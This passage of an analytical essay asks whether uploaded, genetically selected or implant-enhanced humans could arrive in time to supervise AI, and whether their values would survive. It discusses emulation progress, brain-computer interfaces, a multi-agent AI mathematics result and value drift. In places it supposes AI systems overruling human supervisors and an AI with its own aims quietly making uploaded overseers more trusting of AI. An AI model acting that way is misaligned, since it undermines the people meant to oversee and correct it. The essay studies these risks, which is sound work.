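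Sharing what copies have learned is harder still. Suppose two copies of a councillor spend a month apart, one studying chemistry and the other law. Each has changed a vast number of synapses and grown some that the other lacks. No one yet knows how to merge the two brains into one that knows both subjects, and averaging the synapse strengths might well ruin both. The chemist would have to teach the lawyer by talking, as people do now.

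### Methods that can and can't be extended

Chalmers has a more general reason to doubt that emulation leads to superintelligence. He calls a method of making intelligent systems extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction isn't extendible, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation isn't extendible either, because a sharper scan and a more detailed model only bring the copy closer to the original, and that improvement ends once the copy is perfect.

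Once researchers have trained one capable machine learning system, they can often get a better one by changing the learning algorithm or training for longer.

Chalmers thinks emulation could still be useful. Emulated researchers running on fast hardware, or in large groups, might find an extendible method much sooner than biological ones. Brain simulations might teach us how thinking works, and engineers might learn to modify emulated brains. But in each case something other than emulation produces the extra intelligence. This is a problem for anyone who hopes uploads will keep humans ahead of AI. If uploads discover a better learning algorithm, AI developers can probably use it more easily than the uploads can, because developers can train a new system from scratch without having to preserve an existing person.

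Biological brains are also limited by slow neurons and, as Chalmers notes, possibly by their layout. In a comment on *We have to Upgrade*, AI risk researcher Carl Shulman doubts that brain–computer interfaces could make adults much more intelligent, because much of the variation in human ability arises while the brain is first developing. Shulman also thinks the bottleneck is how fast people think, not how fast they can exchange information with a machine. If so, cutting the delay between human and machine to milliseconds, as Buterin suggested, would not remove the main bottleneck.

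The point about development also applies to uploads, because a scan of an adult captures a brain that has already developed. Engineers could in principle simulate a new childhood with a better brain, but the result would be a different person from the one who was scanned.

### Ten thousand agents for 88 hours

In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The problem asks whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down, with the fluid's speed growing without limit in a finite time. They can, even when the fluid starts at rest and the outside force on it is smooth.

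OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how its AI agents found the proof. OpenAI split the agents into groups that could talk among themselves, and gave different groups different versions of the problem. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. Staff then moved agents from other problems and gave them that solution to build on. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once. They exchanged 2.7 million messages and found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model then took 17 hours to write a version that a computer could check.

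Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck estimated the computing cost at several million dollars. On the memo's figures, running a single upload for the same 88 hours would cost roughly as much. At five times human speed, the upload would get 440 hours of thinking, or eleven working weeks. Running 10,000 uploads for 88 hours would cost about $35 billion and require 200 million H100s, twice the memo's forecast for the world total at the end of 2027.

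Another difference is that OpenAI was still training its model during the effort, and staff switched the agents to a further trained version partway through. The agents could then continue from the work already done, but with a more capable mind. No group of human researchers has ever done this, and uploads couldn't either unless somebody had already worked out how to improve them. OpenAI also collected the most useful insights from each group of agents and passed them to the others, which uploads could do too, since it requires only reading and writing.

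### Can enough speed and enough copies replace quality?

Some people think quality matters less than this comparison suggests. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, an online dialogue, discusses a plan to upload AI safety researchers and run them faster. The plan assumes that ordinary human researchers could solve the problem without becoming cleverer if they had enough time.

History strongly supports this view. People with brains much like ours made stone tools and, generations later, wrote down the Navier–Stokes equations. The main changes in between were the number of people, the time they had, and the written work they inherited. Vinge's sped-up dog would never have an insight because dogs can't write anything down for later dogs to use. Humans can, so a mind good enough to build on its own past work may need only more time to reach superintelligence.

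The Navier–Stokes proof fits this view better than it might seem to. Quanta Magazine explains that the human mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed the basic strategy and mainly lacked a way to keep the outside force smooth. Martínez-Zoroa said it would have been nice to complete the proof themselves, which suggests he didn't consider it beyond human reach. A few thousand fast copies of him might well have found the proof.

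There is even an argument that speed is always enough to match a superintelligence. A person with a pencil and unlimited paper can carry out any computer program by hand, including one that thinks better than the person does. So a fast enough human could, in principle, do whatever a superintelligent machine does.

A sped-up human could in principle do an AI system's arithmetic by hand, but this would be very slow and wouldn't necessarily lead to understanding. If the system needs a trillion arithmetic steps to produce one word, a person who normally does one step a second would take about 32 years per word at 1,000 times human speed. After centuries of this, the person would have copied out a brilliant plan without necessarily understanding any of it. A council that is supposed to supervise AI would need to understand the plan.

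The case for speed and copies is also weaker outside mathematics. Proofs suit large groups because p is almost zero and because a computer can check the answer. If only one agent in 10,000 succeeds, everybody can find out which one it was. The council's main task is to judge whether an AI system's proposal is safe, and no program can check that. A thousand copies of a councillor could produce many different opinions, but somebody would still have to recognise the right one.

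Copies of the same person are also likely to agree when they are wrong. If ten independent reviewers each have a 20% chance of missing a flaw, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. If the ten are copies of one councillor with the same blind spot, the chance is still close to 20%. Copies can reduce this problem by deliberately trying different approaches, as OpenAI's agents did, but only if the councillor can imagine the right approach.

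Finally, the argument from history compares fast, numerous humans with slow, scarce ones, but the council has to keep up with AI, which is already cheaper to copy and has no 0.1-millisecond step to wait for. By the memo's estimate, the chips that run one upload could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. If speed and numbers can replace quality, AI will have more of both for the same money. Otherwise, the councillors will have to change how they think, which nobody knows how to do.

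## Could uploaded or enhanced humans arrive in time to keep control of AI?

The country with the council of twelve couldn't get its uploads today, in December 2026, because no laboratory has emulated even a mouse brain. The councillors couldn't get brain implants either, unless they had disabilities severe enough to qualify for a clinical trial, and screening embryos would help only their children.

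Uploads or enhanced people can help keep control of AI only if they arrive before AI systems can overrule their human supervisors. Nobody knows when AI systems will be able to do that. Most writers use the arrival of AGI (AI that can do nearly all the mental work humans can) as the benchmark, because AGI could also do most of the research that leads to stronger AI.

### A worm, a fly and a speck of cortex

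Neuroscientists have complete wiring maps only for very small animals. Most of the figures below come from Zanichelli and colleagues, with newer results for the fly.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Best simulations so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | Complete, for several individuals | Crawling and simple reactions |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Images complete, tracing unfinished | Eye movements and a few reflexes |
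| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete | Walking to food, eating, grooming |
| Mouse | 70 million | About 0.2% of the brain | Patches of cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | About a millionth of the brain | Simplified neurons, mainly to test the computers |

The worm C. elegans is the best test of whether a wiring map is enough to emulate a nervous system, because researchers have had its map since 1986. Forty years later, nobody has a faithful emulation. The best model, BAAIWorm, crawls in a realistic zigzag and responds to some things around it, but its synapses never change, so unlike real worms, it can't learn which smells go with food.

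Part of the trouble is that worm neurons also communicate by releasing chemicals that act outside the synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers stimulated neurons in the worm's head and measured how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. Because of these chemicals, signals often took routes that the wiring map didn't predict. No one has recorded 90% of a worm's neurons at once, either. In one of the larger studies, each worm was recorded for 16 minutes of its life of about two weeks.

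In March 2026 a startup called Eon Systems connected a simulated fly brain to a simulated fly body. The fly followed taste cues to a slice of virtual banana, stopped to clean dust off its antennae, and ate. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the company plans to emulate a mouse within two years.

Eon Systems' own account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. The team says that a fly has over 1,000 neurons carrying commands from brain to body, and that the simulation uses only a few of them to tell the body when to turn, walk, groom or eat. Separate software, trained to imitate real flies, works out how to move the legs. The team chose many of the links between brain and body by hand, and what the simulated fly sees has little effect on what it does. Learning, hormones and internal states such as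 hunger are largely missing.

Brain mapping is going better than brain modelling. In September 2026 researchers published a map of a male fly's whole brain and nerve cord, which Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls the largest brain map to date. The nerve cord carries signals between brain and body, so modellers may have to guess less about that link. Within days, people were posting videos of virtual flies playing the video game Beat Saber and trading cryptocurrency. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault looked into how these worked and concluded, "We have not uploaded flies" (*Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, 2026). Most of the demonstrations with available code didn't run a full loop from sensation to movement, and the Beat Saber player was overtrained on a single track.

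Mineault also explains why success with flies may not carry over to people. A wiring map records the number of connections between neurons, but not how strong they are or how long signals take to cross them. Crude guesses at these values can be good enough for a fly, because fly brains are all very similar and their wiring determines much of their behavior. Learning plays a much larger role in the mammalian cortex, so a human emulation would depend heavily on update rules for learning, which the worm and fly models leave out.

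The field's own standard for a "minimal brain emulation" doesn't require it to learn. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a summary of their longer report, requires the emulation to include nearly all the neurons, an accurate wiring map and several cell types, and to run at the timescale on which neurons fire. If someone announces the first human brain emulation in the 2040s, it could meet this definition and still be unable to form new memories.

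The cost of mapping a brain is falling quickly. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping a mouse brain would take up to 17 years and that human checking alone would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Maximilian Schons, who co-wrote the 2025 report, now thinks five years and $100 million could be enough. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons credits a gel that swells brain tissue until ordinary microscopes can resolve it, protein labels that give each neuron its own colour, and AI that traces neurons through the images. If mapping a mouse brain takes five years, it is hard to see how Eon could emulate one in two years, unless it works without a full map. Schons expects a human brain emulation within the next few decades, and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives the same rough timeframe.

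Recording brain activity is not getting easier at the same rate. Researchers can spend years imaging a dead brain, but they have to measure a living one while it works, and light and electrodes reach only a limited depth. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that single-cell recordings of whole mammalian brains will stay out of reach for the foreseeable future. They plan to learn from worms, fish and flies how structure determines activity, then apply this to brains that nobody can record in full. That might work, but nobody has yet learned how structure determines activity in the worm.

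### Choosing embryos

Genetic selection needs no new theory of the brain. If a couple implants the highest-scoring of n IVF embryos, the expected gain in IQ is

r × s × e(n)

Here s is how much the couple's embryos differ in the relevant genes, as a standard deviation, r is how well the genetic score tracks those differences, from 0 to 1, and e(n) is how far the best of n embryos stands above the average, in standard deviations. A reasonable value for s is 7.5 IQ points. With ten embryos, e(n) is about 1.54, so a perfect genetic score (r = 1) would gain only 11.5 points, roughly the typical gap between two siblings. With a hundred embryos, it would gain about 19. Real scores are far from perfect, and if r is 0.4, choosing from ten embryos gains fewer than five points.

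Laboratories might one day do better by turning cells from the chosen embryos into eggs and sperm, and repeating the selection several times in a dish. Editing genes directly could in principle go further. But a child from an embryo chosen today would turn 20 in 2047, and would then need to learn enough about AI to supervise it. Unless AI stalls or governments hold it back for decades, these children will grow up too late to help keep control of it.

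### What implants do now

Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain implant company, operated on its first patient in January 2024. By January 2026 it had 21 participants, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink : 21 participants, des essais dans 4 pays, une voix rendue* (2026). No regulator has approved the device for general use. The implant's electrodes pick up activity in the brain area that controls the hands and arms, and software turns that activity into movements of a cursor or a robotic arm.

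Engineers measure the speed of these devices in bits per second, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that an able-bodied person using a mouse manages 8 to 10. The Russian-language article *Курсор научился «телепортироваться», скорость выше, чем у здоровых людей* (2026) reports that Neuralink announced a record of 11.32 in October 2026. This is a wonderful result for someone who can't move their hands, but the councillors can already use a mouse, so they would gain almost nothing.

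Typing speeds show how far brain implants are from letting people keep up with machines. Some Neuralink participants type up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes a separate trial in which a participant reached 22 words a minute with 1.6% of words wrong. The AI agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem exchanged nearly 13 messages in the time the fastest of these typists would take to write one word.

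Better hardware is coming. Paradromics, a rival company, reports a rate of over 200 bits per second on its own benchmark in *Think Fast*, though it did so before giving anyone a long-term implant. Its first patient to get one received it in June 2026, and Paradromics announced that by September she was using it to talk to her grandchildren on the phone. Even so, a thousand electrodes pick up at most 0.001% of the brain, according to Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026). Aleph is developing a competing ultrasound technology, but it is hard to dispute that the electrodes pick up only a tiny fraction of the brain.

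In all these trials, the implant only carries information out of the brain. The person can give commands more easily, but doesn't know more or reason better.

OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman co-founded Merge Labs, which launched in January 2026 with $252 million. Observer's *Sam Altman's Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk's Neuralink* (2026) says Merge hopes to reach neurons with molecules and ultrasound rather than implants in brain tissue, and is thinking "in decades rather than years". The company's statement, reprinted in Live Forever Club's *Merge Labs* (2026), calls for increasing both bandwidth and coverage of the brain by several orders of magnitude. Merge had published no human data by spring 2026, according to BCI.INTEL's device database entry *Merge Ultrasound BCI*.

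### The case for uploading people first

If emulation did come before AGI, it might be very valuable. Salamon argues this in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman. A powerful AI could have almost any goals, and most goals would leave no room for us. An upload starts as a copy of a particular person, with human values and a known history. People also have long experience managing other people, so they could design many of the safeguards before the first upload existed.

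The other half of the case is that fast uploads could give the leader in an AI race more time to work on safety. The United States was about four years ahead of the next country in building an atomic bomb. If the leading country in an AI race had a similar lead and could run uploads at 1,000 times human speed, the uploads would have 4,000 subjective years to work out how to build AI safely before anyone caught up. The country could then be careful and still stay ahead, whereas the leader in an ordinary race has to choose between the two.

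Salamon also points out that faster computers, which usually make AI programs harder to follow, would speed up the uploads too. An upload watching an experimental AI therefore wouldn't see it get faster from one generation of hardware to the next.

The lead could be much smaller and still be worth having. At a speed-up factor of five, it would be only 20 years. Even at 1,000, the uploads would get through about 360 years' worth of research, not 4,000, if 1% of the work had to wait for the outside world.

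Salamon and Shulman don't claim the lead would last. "Whole Brain Emulation is not a stable state," Salamon warns, because if human researchers can design AGI, uploaded ones can design it faster. A world with uploads therefore ends up with either AGI or a permanent halt to research. Because a reckless leader could use uploads to speed up research rather than to gain time to think, the strategy works only if the first people with uploads are careful and stay careful for what might feel like centuries.

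Salamon thought having emulation first would probably improve our chances, but was least sure whether anyone could make that happen. Emulation needs better computers, brain imaging and understanding of how neurons compute, all of which could also speed up brain-like AI.

### After AGI, or during a pause

The 2026 memo, which casts doubt on emulation, estimates that AGI is probably five to ten years away and human emulation well beyond that. Once AGI exists, it could do most of the thinking needed to build emulations, but a person or robot would still have to handle the tissue, and the main steps have to happen in order.

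Researchers would first run experiments to find the update rules. The neurons need months to mature, and nobody knows how many measurements would be needed. A million might cost $100 million, and a hundred million might cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Researchers would then emulate a mouse to check that the rules were right and that they were collecting the right information. They couldn't sensibly skip this step, because scanning destroys the brain. If they scanned a councillor and then discovered that some molecule they hadn't stained for was essential to memory, the councillor would be lost. They would scan a human only after emulating the mouse. Scanning one human brain in a year would take about 16,000 microscopes and well over a thousand workers, and doing it in three months would take about four times as many of both.

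The memo estimates a total of about six months if almost everything works the first time and someone spends around $10 billion on equipment, but more realistically over a year. That is a long time to be behind when OpenAI's agents needed less than four days for Navier–Stokes. AGI could improve AI throughout that year, and the uploads would then arrive with ordinary human abilities and use an enormous amount of electricity.

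Having AGI build the uploads creates another difficulty. Software would trace the neurons and infer the rules they follow, and no human could check every synapse. An AI with its own aims could make a councillor slightly more trusting of AI, and everyone would have to rely on other AI systems to notice. The councillors' own brains would then depend on the systems they were supposed to supervise.

Uploads would still matter if AI development stopped for long enough. This is the case in which the memo finds them most useful: governments see the danger, agree on a moratorium, and use the pause to produce uploads. Research done before AGI would then help only if it brought the uploads forward past the moment when the moratorium would otherwise have collapsed. If the moratorium has a constant chance h of collapsing each month, the uploads take T months, and earlier research saves a small part Δ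 of that time, the probability that the saving makes the difference is approximately

h × Δ × e^(−hT)

This probability is largest when h = 1/T. If h is much higher, the moratorium collapses long before the uploads are ready, and if it is much lower, the moratorium would have lasted anyway. By the memo's guess, $100 million of research today would save about 0.3 months. If T is 12 months, that makes the probability at most 0.9%. This figure assumes a moratorium in which uploads would be useful, which the memo gives only a 1% chance.

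These numbers are mostly guesses, and the most important assumption is that the pause would be short and begin after AGI exists. If governments instead halted the race before AGI for 40 years, ordinary neuroscience might produce uploads without AGI's help, and even the children from today's embryo clinics would be middle-aged.

But a 40-year pause would itself require extraordinary human control. Governments would have to find and stop every serious AI project in the world, using unenhanced officials. Uploads would play no part in that, but they could help later, when people would have to decide whether to end the pause and what to build if they did.

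### Half an emulation

Some opponents of emulation research think it would do harm by speeding up AI before anyone could be uploaded. On the way to a complete human emulation, researchers would get accurate models of single neurons, then of small circuits, then perhaps of some of the rules by which the cortex learns. These partial results are of little use for uploading a person until the rest are ready, but an AI company could use a better learning rule as soon as it was published. On this view, the project would do harm from its first real successes onwards and do good only if it were finished, which most projects this hard never are.

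*Neurotech Notables #56* (2026) reports that Jeff Bezos led a $500 million investment in Flourish, which plans to draw on neuroscience to build algorithms and chips that learn faster. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, so better-funded companies could well end up using their most useful findings.

The easiest way to finish an emulation early is to train a neural network to fill gaps in the brain data. But training finds an algorithm that works, which need not be the one humans use, so the result might resemble a person for half a minute and then slowly become something else. This shortcut makes the emulation more like ordinary AI, which removes the reason for wanting an emulation in the first place.

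One reply is that some of the work is safe. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued in 2023 that mapping the brain's wiring seems good for AI risk. A wiring map records the structure one brain ended up with but not the rules that produced it, and AI companies would mainly want the rules. The evidence so far supports this argument. Researchers have had a worm's wiring map for forty years and a fly's for about two, and neither has visibly improved AI.

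Opponents can answer that neuroscience isn't yet advanced enough to be dangerous, and that a tool for copying a whole brain can also copy a useful piece of cortex. If the map is safe because it lacks the update rules, it is also not enough to run a person, so anyone who wants a working council of uploads still has to find those rules.

Secrecy is another possible answer. A single closed project could withhold its partial results until it had emulated a person. But emulation would take many years and a very large staff, and people who left for other jobs would take their knowledge with them. Competitors could also learn where to look from just a rumour that some method works.

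The memo estimates that spending $100 million on emulation research would bring AGI forward by about a day. Its reason for not funding the research is that it would achieve little, not that it would be dangerous. The disagreement is about whether brains still contain something that AI developers need and can't find for themselves. The agents that solved Navier–Stokes did so without a map of anyone's brain, so AI developers apparently don't need one, at least for mathematics.

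Brain emulation research is most dangerous in the same situation where it has the best chance of producing uploads in time. If AI developers can build AGI without learning from the brain, partial emulations are fairly harmless, but AGI will probably arrive long before uploads. If they can't, AI progress will stall because it lacks some technique the brain uses, and uploads might have time to catch up, but every step towards uploading risks revealing that technique to AI developers.

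### Merging with AI

Merging with AI seems to avoid the race. A person whose mind is joined to an AI should become more capable whenever the AI does, and nobody has to understand the brain well enough to copy it. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) describes Merge Labs' mission as bridging biological and artificial intelligence to increase "human ability, agency, and experience".

Altman wrote in 2017 that the merge had already begun, and guessed that it would happen between 2025 and 2075. His evidence, as R&D World quotes it, was that "our phones control us", social media feeds determine how we feel, and search engines decide what we think. Taken literally, this describes people who lost control by merging with machines, which counts against merging as a way to keep control. A merged system may be very powerful, but its human part could have anything from full control over it to none.

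Existing implants divide the work between user and software in different ways. In one new Neuralink mode, the software infers where the user wants the cursor and moves it there in a single jump. The user still decides where the cursor should go, and can see a wrong guess immediately and correct it.

A feature that Neuralink's engineers built in October 2026 leaves more to the machine. A patient who can no longer speak thinks "Hey Neuralink" followed by a task, and an agent running Grok, the AI from Musk's company xAI, carries out the task on the computer by itself. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink : privé de parole, il téléphone de nouveau à sa femme* describes it as one of eight functions the team prototyped in three days at the patient's home. The patient only chooses the task, and the agent decides how to do it. This is fine for looking up a train time, but if a councillor thinks "make the electricity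 grid safer", the agent makes nearly all the decisions that matter.

Suppose the AI offers the councillor eight plans for the grid, and the councillor picks one. If all eight are equally likely to be picked, the choice carries three bits of information. The AI made a much larger choice when it selected those eight from all the plans it could have offered. If the councillor takes the AI's top-ranked plan 95% of the time, and otherwise picks evenly among the rest, the choice carries less than half a bit on average. A faster connection wouldn't help, because the slow part is working out which plan is best. Today's implants can send three bits in about a quarter of a second, which is about as fast as a finger can.

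The number of bits in a decision doesn't measure its importance, since a one-bit veto can stop a war. But the councillor needs a reason to use the veto, and if everything the councillor knows about the plans comes from the AI, that reason will have to come from the AI too.

The human half is also slower than the AI half. A biological brain takes a good fraction of a second to react, and software could take thousands of steps in that time. Each pause for the human slows the whole system, so a country that let the AI half continue without waiting would have an advantage over one that didn't. The implant would still work perfectly, but it would be used less and less.

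We can test which half is deciding by imagining a change to each. The human is in charge if the system would act differently when the councillor wanted something different, but would keep the same aims if engineers swapped in another AI. Both are clearly true in the cursor example. It is harder to tell with the eight plans, because a different AI would have offered different plans.

The answers become much less clear once information can flow both ways. Merge Labs hopes to transmit to the brain as well as receive from it. OpenAI, which is working with the company, expects such devices to need AI to interpret a person's intentions from weak and noisy signals. Such software has to complete half-formed intentions using its own predictions of what people want. For example, a councillor might be vaguely inclined to delay a new AI system. The software might interpret this as a wish for a short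 review and send that idea back to the councillor, who would experience it as their own thought and approve it. A different AI might have interpreted the same vague feeling as a wish to cancel the system, and the councillor might have approved that just as readily.

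## Would an uploaded or enhanced mind keep its human values?

Suppose the twelve councillors are uploaded in time, the AI systems still follow orders, and old friends agree that all twelve sound like themselves. The voters chose them largely for what they cared about, so the plan now depends on whether they still care about it.

Value drift is a change in what a mind cares about that the mind did not choose on the basis of reasons. A councillor has drifted if they stop minding other people's pain because engineers modelled one receptor slightly wrong, but not if they drop a favourite tax after reading the evidence. Whether every change that comes with reasons is legitimate is a separate and harder question. The voters need the councillors to keep roughly the values they campaigned on, not just human values in some general sense, which Stalin also had.

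### Errors in the copy

Patients who lose a large piece of brain to injury or surgery can often still think and speak, so an emulation could probably survive small errors in how its neurons respond from one millisecond to the next. Learning is easier to disrupt. Lack of sleep and benzodiazepines, a common group of sedatives, both make it harder to form new memories. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules would probably resemble a person who has taken some unknown drug every day for years. Friends would recognise the person, but the emulation would learn and handle its emotions differently, and would slowly develop a different personality.

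An error in the rules that update an emulation's synapses would be hard to catch because it has almost no effect at first. When the emulation starts running, its synapses are still those of the scanned brain, so its memories, jokes and opinions are right. The update rules begin to matter only as it has new experiences, so tests in the first week mostly check the accuracy of the scan. Suppose a councillor's emulation learns very slightly more from bad outcomes than her brain did. She would pass the early tests, but ten subjective years later she might support surveillance that she once campaigned against. She would have a sensible explanation, since she could point to bad things that had happened in those years.

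Nobody could compare her with the original, because the scan destroyed it. Engineers could compare the councillors with one another. If all twelve grew more fearful than people normally do, that would be a warning, though not a conclusive one, because dying, waking up as software and taking charge of a country's AI might make anybody fearful.

### Parts that were never human

If engineers fill a gap in the brain data by training a neural network, that network may do its job in a non-human way. Training it to imitate the councillor would help, but only in situations like those in the training data, and nobody has data on how she behaves after fifty years of supervising AI.

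A trained substitute for an uploaded person's retina would probably not change her politics, but a trained substitute for the rules by which experience changes what she finds rewarding would shape everything she comes to want. These rules are also among the hardest parts to measure. The methods that show a synapse in enough detail destroy the tissue, so researchers can't watch the same synapse change over several days. The rules are therefore among the parts of an emulation most likely to be trained guesses.

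### Changing a brain on purpose

Better neuroscience could in principle solve both of these problems, but it would not make enhancement safe in the same way, because even a perfect emulation stops being a faithful copy once engineers start improving it. Bostrom and Sandberg warn in *The Wisdom of Nature* that tampering with complex evolved systems that people don't understand well often fails or causes new harm. Engineers can't protect values by leaving one part of the brain alone, because the brain doesn't store them in a separate place. What a person wants depends partly on which regions send the strongest signals, and almost any large improvement changes that balance.

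Williams syndrome gives some idea of how a change to the brain can alter social feelings. People with this condition lack a short stretch of chromosome 7. Most of their mental abilities are impaired, and some never learn basic arithmetic, but they often talk fluently and are extraordinarily sociable. As children they don't show the usual fear of strangers. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon attributes this to the brain's proportions. The back of the cortex is smaller than normal but the frontal lobes are not, so frontal signals, including some social emotions, have more influence than usual. Some people suspect instead that the children practise the one thing they do well, but that wouldn't explain why they aren't afraid of strangers.

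If Deacon is right, changing the relative size of two brain regions can change how much someone trusts people. An engineer who enlarged a councillor's frontal cortex to improve her planning would be changing the same proportions in the same direction, and might make her an excellent planner who believes whatever she is told.

An enhanced brain might work very well and still not want quite the same things as before. Biological systems are generally robust, and after an injury other parts of the brain can often take over some of the lost work, so a brain might adapt to enhancements if engineers made each change slowly. But it would adapt by rewiring itself, which could also change its values.

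Speeding up every part of the brain equally changes its timing relative to its surroundings, though it seems safer because it keeps the parts in proportion. People learn not to hurt others partly by seeing them wince. To a councillor running at 100 times human speed, a wince half a second after her remark would seem to come 50 seconds later, when she may be thinking about something else.

### Power, solitude and four hundred years

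Even a perfect copy that nobody altered would lead a very strange life. The council would have more power than any government in history, and if its members thought 100 times faster than ordinary humans, they would have hardly anyone to talk to except one another.

*Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (Bendahan et al., 2015) tested the effect of power with games played for real money. Participants assigned to be leaders decided how much they and their followers would earn. They could choose an option that paid them more but left the group as a whole worse off. Leaders with more followers, or with more options to choose from, took more for themselves. People who scored high on honesty behaved better at the start, but their honesty didn't protect them from the effect of power.

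Katherine DeCelles and colleagues found more encouraging results in *Does power corrupt or enable?* (2012). Power went with selfishness only among people who cared little about being moral. If that is right, voters could solve much of the problem by choosing good councillors. But if Bendahan and colleagues are right, power would still corrupt those councillors, only from a better starting point. Neither result transfers easily to councillors, because the participants had power over a few strangers and small sums of money, for a short time, and nobody could vote them out. The experiments give a reason to expect some effect, but we can't infer from them how large it would be in someone who controls a country's AI systems for decades.

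The evidence on isolation comes from situations more like the council's. In 2010 and 2011, six healthy men spent 520 days in a sealed mock spacecraft in Moscow. Messages to and from mission control were delayed, as they would be on a trip to Mars. Mathias Basner and colleagues reported in 2014 that one man had symptoms of depression in 93% of the weeks, and another slept badly for so long that he was often less alert. Two showed no problems. The crew reported five times as many conflicts with mission control as with one another, which isn't a good sign for relations between the council and the voters, who would have a role like mission control's.

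At 100 times human speed, the councillors would live through 520 days in a little over five days of real time. They would have some advantages over the crew, such as a simulated world as large and pleasant as the computer allows, but the crew knew when they would get out. At the more realistic five times human speed, talking with a voter would be slow and irritating but possible, and this part of the problem would be much smaller.

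Nobody has evidence of how a person would change over 400 years. Over ordinary lifetimes, people may change more than they think. In 2016 Mathew Harris and colleagues compared teachers' ratings of Scottish 14-year-olds with ratings of the same people at about 77, and found little sign that their characters had stayed the same. The study had only 174 participants at the end, and different people did the rating each time, which would hide some real stability. It also measured traits such as perseverance, which aren't the same as values. Still, it would be odd to assume that a councillor's character will hardly change over more than six times as long.

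*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill for the research organisation Forethought, uses an analogy to explain why similar people might end up with very different values. Two people who start at the same spot and walk ten metres will still be close together, whichever directions they choose. If they walk a hundred miles, a small difference in direction will leave them far apart. The essay applies this to moral reflection, and adds that the differences could become enormous once people can upload, modify themselves and choose between differently trained AI advisers. We may agree about values now only because nobody has taken this process very far.

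### A hundred small steps

Suppose engineers alter a councillor 100 times, and each alteration has a 1% chance of corrupting her values without anybody noticing. If the steps are independent, the chance that none of them corrupts her is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

Now suppose a reviewer checks her after every step, and catches and reverses nine in ten corruptions. The risk per step falls to 0.1%, and the chance of getting through all 100 steps unharmed rises to 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. A second, equally good reviewer who made unrelated mistakes would raise it to 99%.

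The 1% is invented, and nobody knows the real figure. Later alterations are probably riskier than early ones, because they act on a brain that is already further from anything evolution tested. If the risk climbs steadily from 1% at the first step to 3% at the last, the 37% falls to about 13%. The assumption that the steps are independent is also doubtful, because one bad step can lead to others. For example, a councillor who has become slightly too fond of risk will agree more readily to the next alteration.

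If the reviewers share a blind spot, as two copies of one councillor would, adding the second leaves the chance at 90%.

Dependence between steps can also make the total risk smaller. Suppose all the danger comes from a 1% chance that the engineers' theory of motivation is wrong. Then a hundred steps are no more likely to corrupt her than one, and her chance of being fine is still 99%. But if the theory is wrong, the same mistake has probably corrupted the other eleven councillors too.

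The direction of the changes matters as much as their number. If each step moves her values the same small distance in a random direction, most of the movements cancel out, and after 100 steps she will typically be about ten times as far from her starting point as after one. If every step goes the same way, she will be 100 times as far away. Changes that all serve one purpose, such as making her a better planner, could easily go the same way. A reviewer who compares each version only with the one before couldn't tell the two cases apart, so someone also has to keep comparing her with the woman who won the election.

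### Whom can anyone trust with the universe?

How much drift in a person's values is acceptable depends on what the person can do afterwards. If your neighbour's values change a little, you may have a few more arguments. Carlsmith's *An even deeper atheism* considers a neighbour who can remake the world.

Carlsmith begins with a claim about machines by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky thinks human value is fragile, so a future shaped by almost the right goals could still be worth nearly nothing. For instance, if a very powerful AI had all our values except a dislike of boredom, it might spend eternity repeating a single excellent experience.

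The reasoning behind this is called extremal Goodhart. Two goals can lead to the same choice in nearly all ordinary situations and to completely different choices in extreme ones. Forethought gives the example of one person who wants people to feel pleasure and another who wants people to get what they wish for. Both will build hospitals, because healthy people feel more pleasure and get more of what they wish for. But if the first person could redesign minds to feel as much pleasure as possible, the result might be minds in featureless bliss with hardly any wishes, which the second would find close to worthless. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that nobody can find out in advance where a goal will stop being a good guide, and that general-purpose AI therefore needs a limit on how hard it optimises.

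Nothing in this argument applies only to machines, and Carlsmith asks why humans should be exempt. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy with a future of repeated bliss, or with spending their lives in a machine that supplies convincing experiences. Classical utilitarians, who care about both happiness and suffering, agree on most practical questions with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer to leave it empty. Even two classical utilitarians could come into conflict if they had slightly different ideas of the perfect pleasure.

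Carlsmith then applies the argument within a single life. If small differences in values are disastrous, you can't trust even your future self, whose values might shift after reading a book, falling in love or getting indigestion. It would follow that "this precise person-moment needs to become dictator". Carlsmith doesn't believe this, but wants to show where the assumptions lead if nothing limits them. Carlsmith thinks many humans would do far better with the universe than a machine that wanted paperclips.

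The councillor faces this problem in practice, because tomorrow's version of her will be altered as well as a day older. If she believes that value is this fragile, she should refuse every alteration or use her power to make her present values permanent, but either choice would wreck the plan.

### Why a little drift may not be fatal

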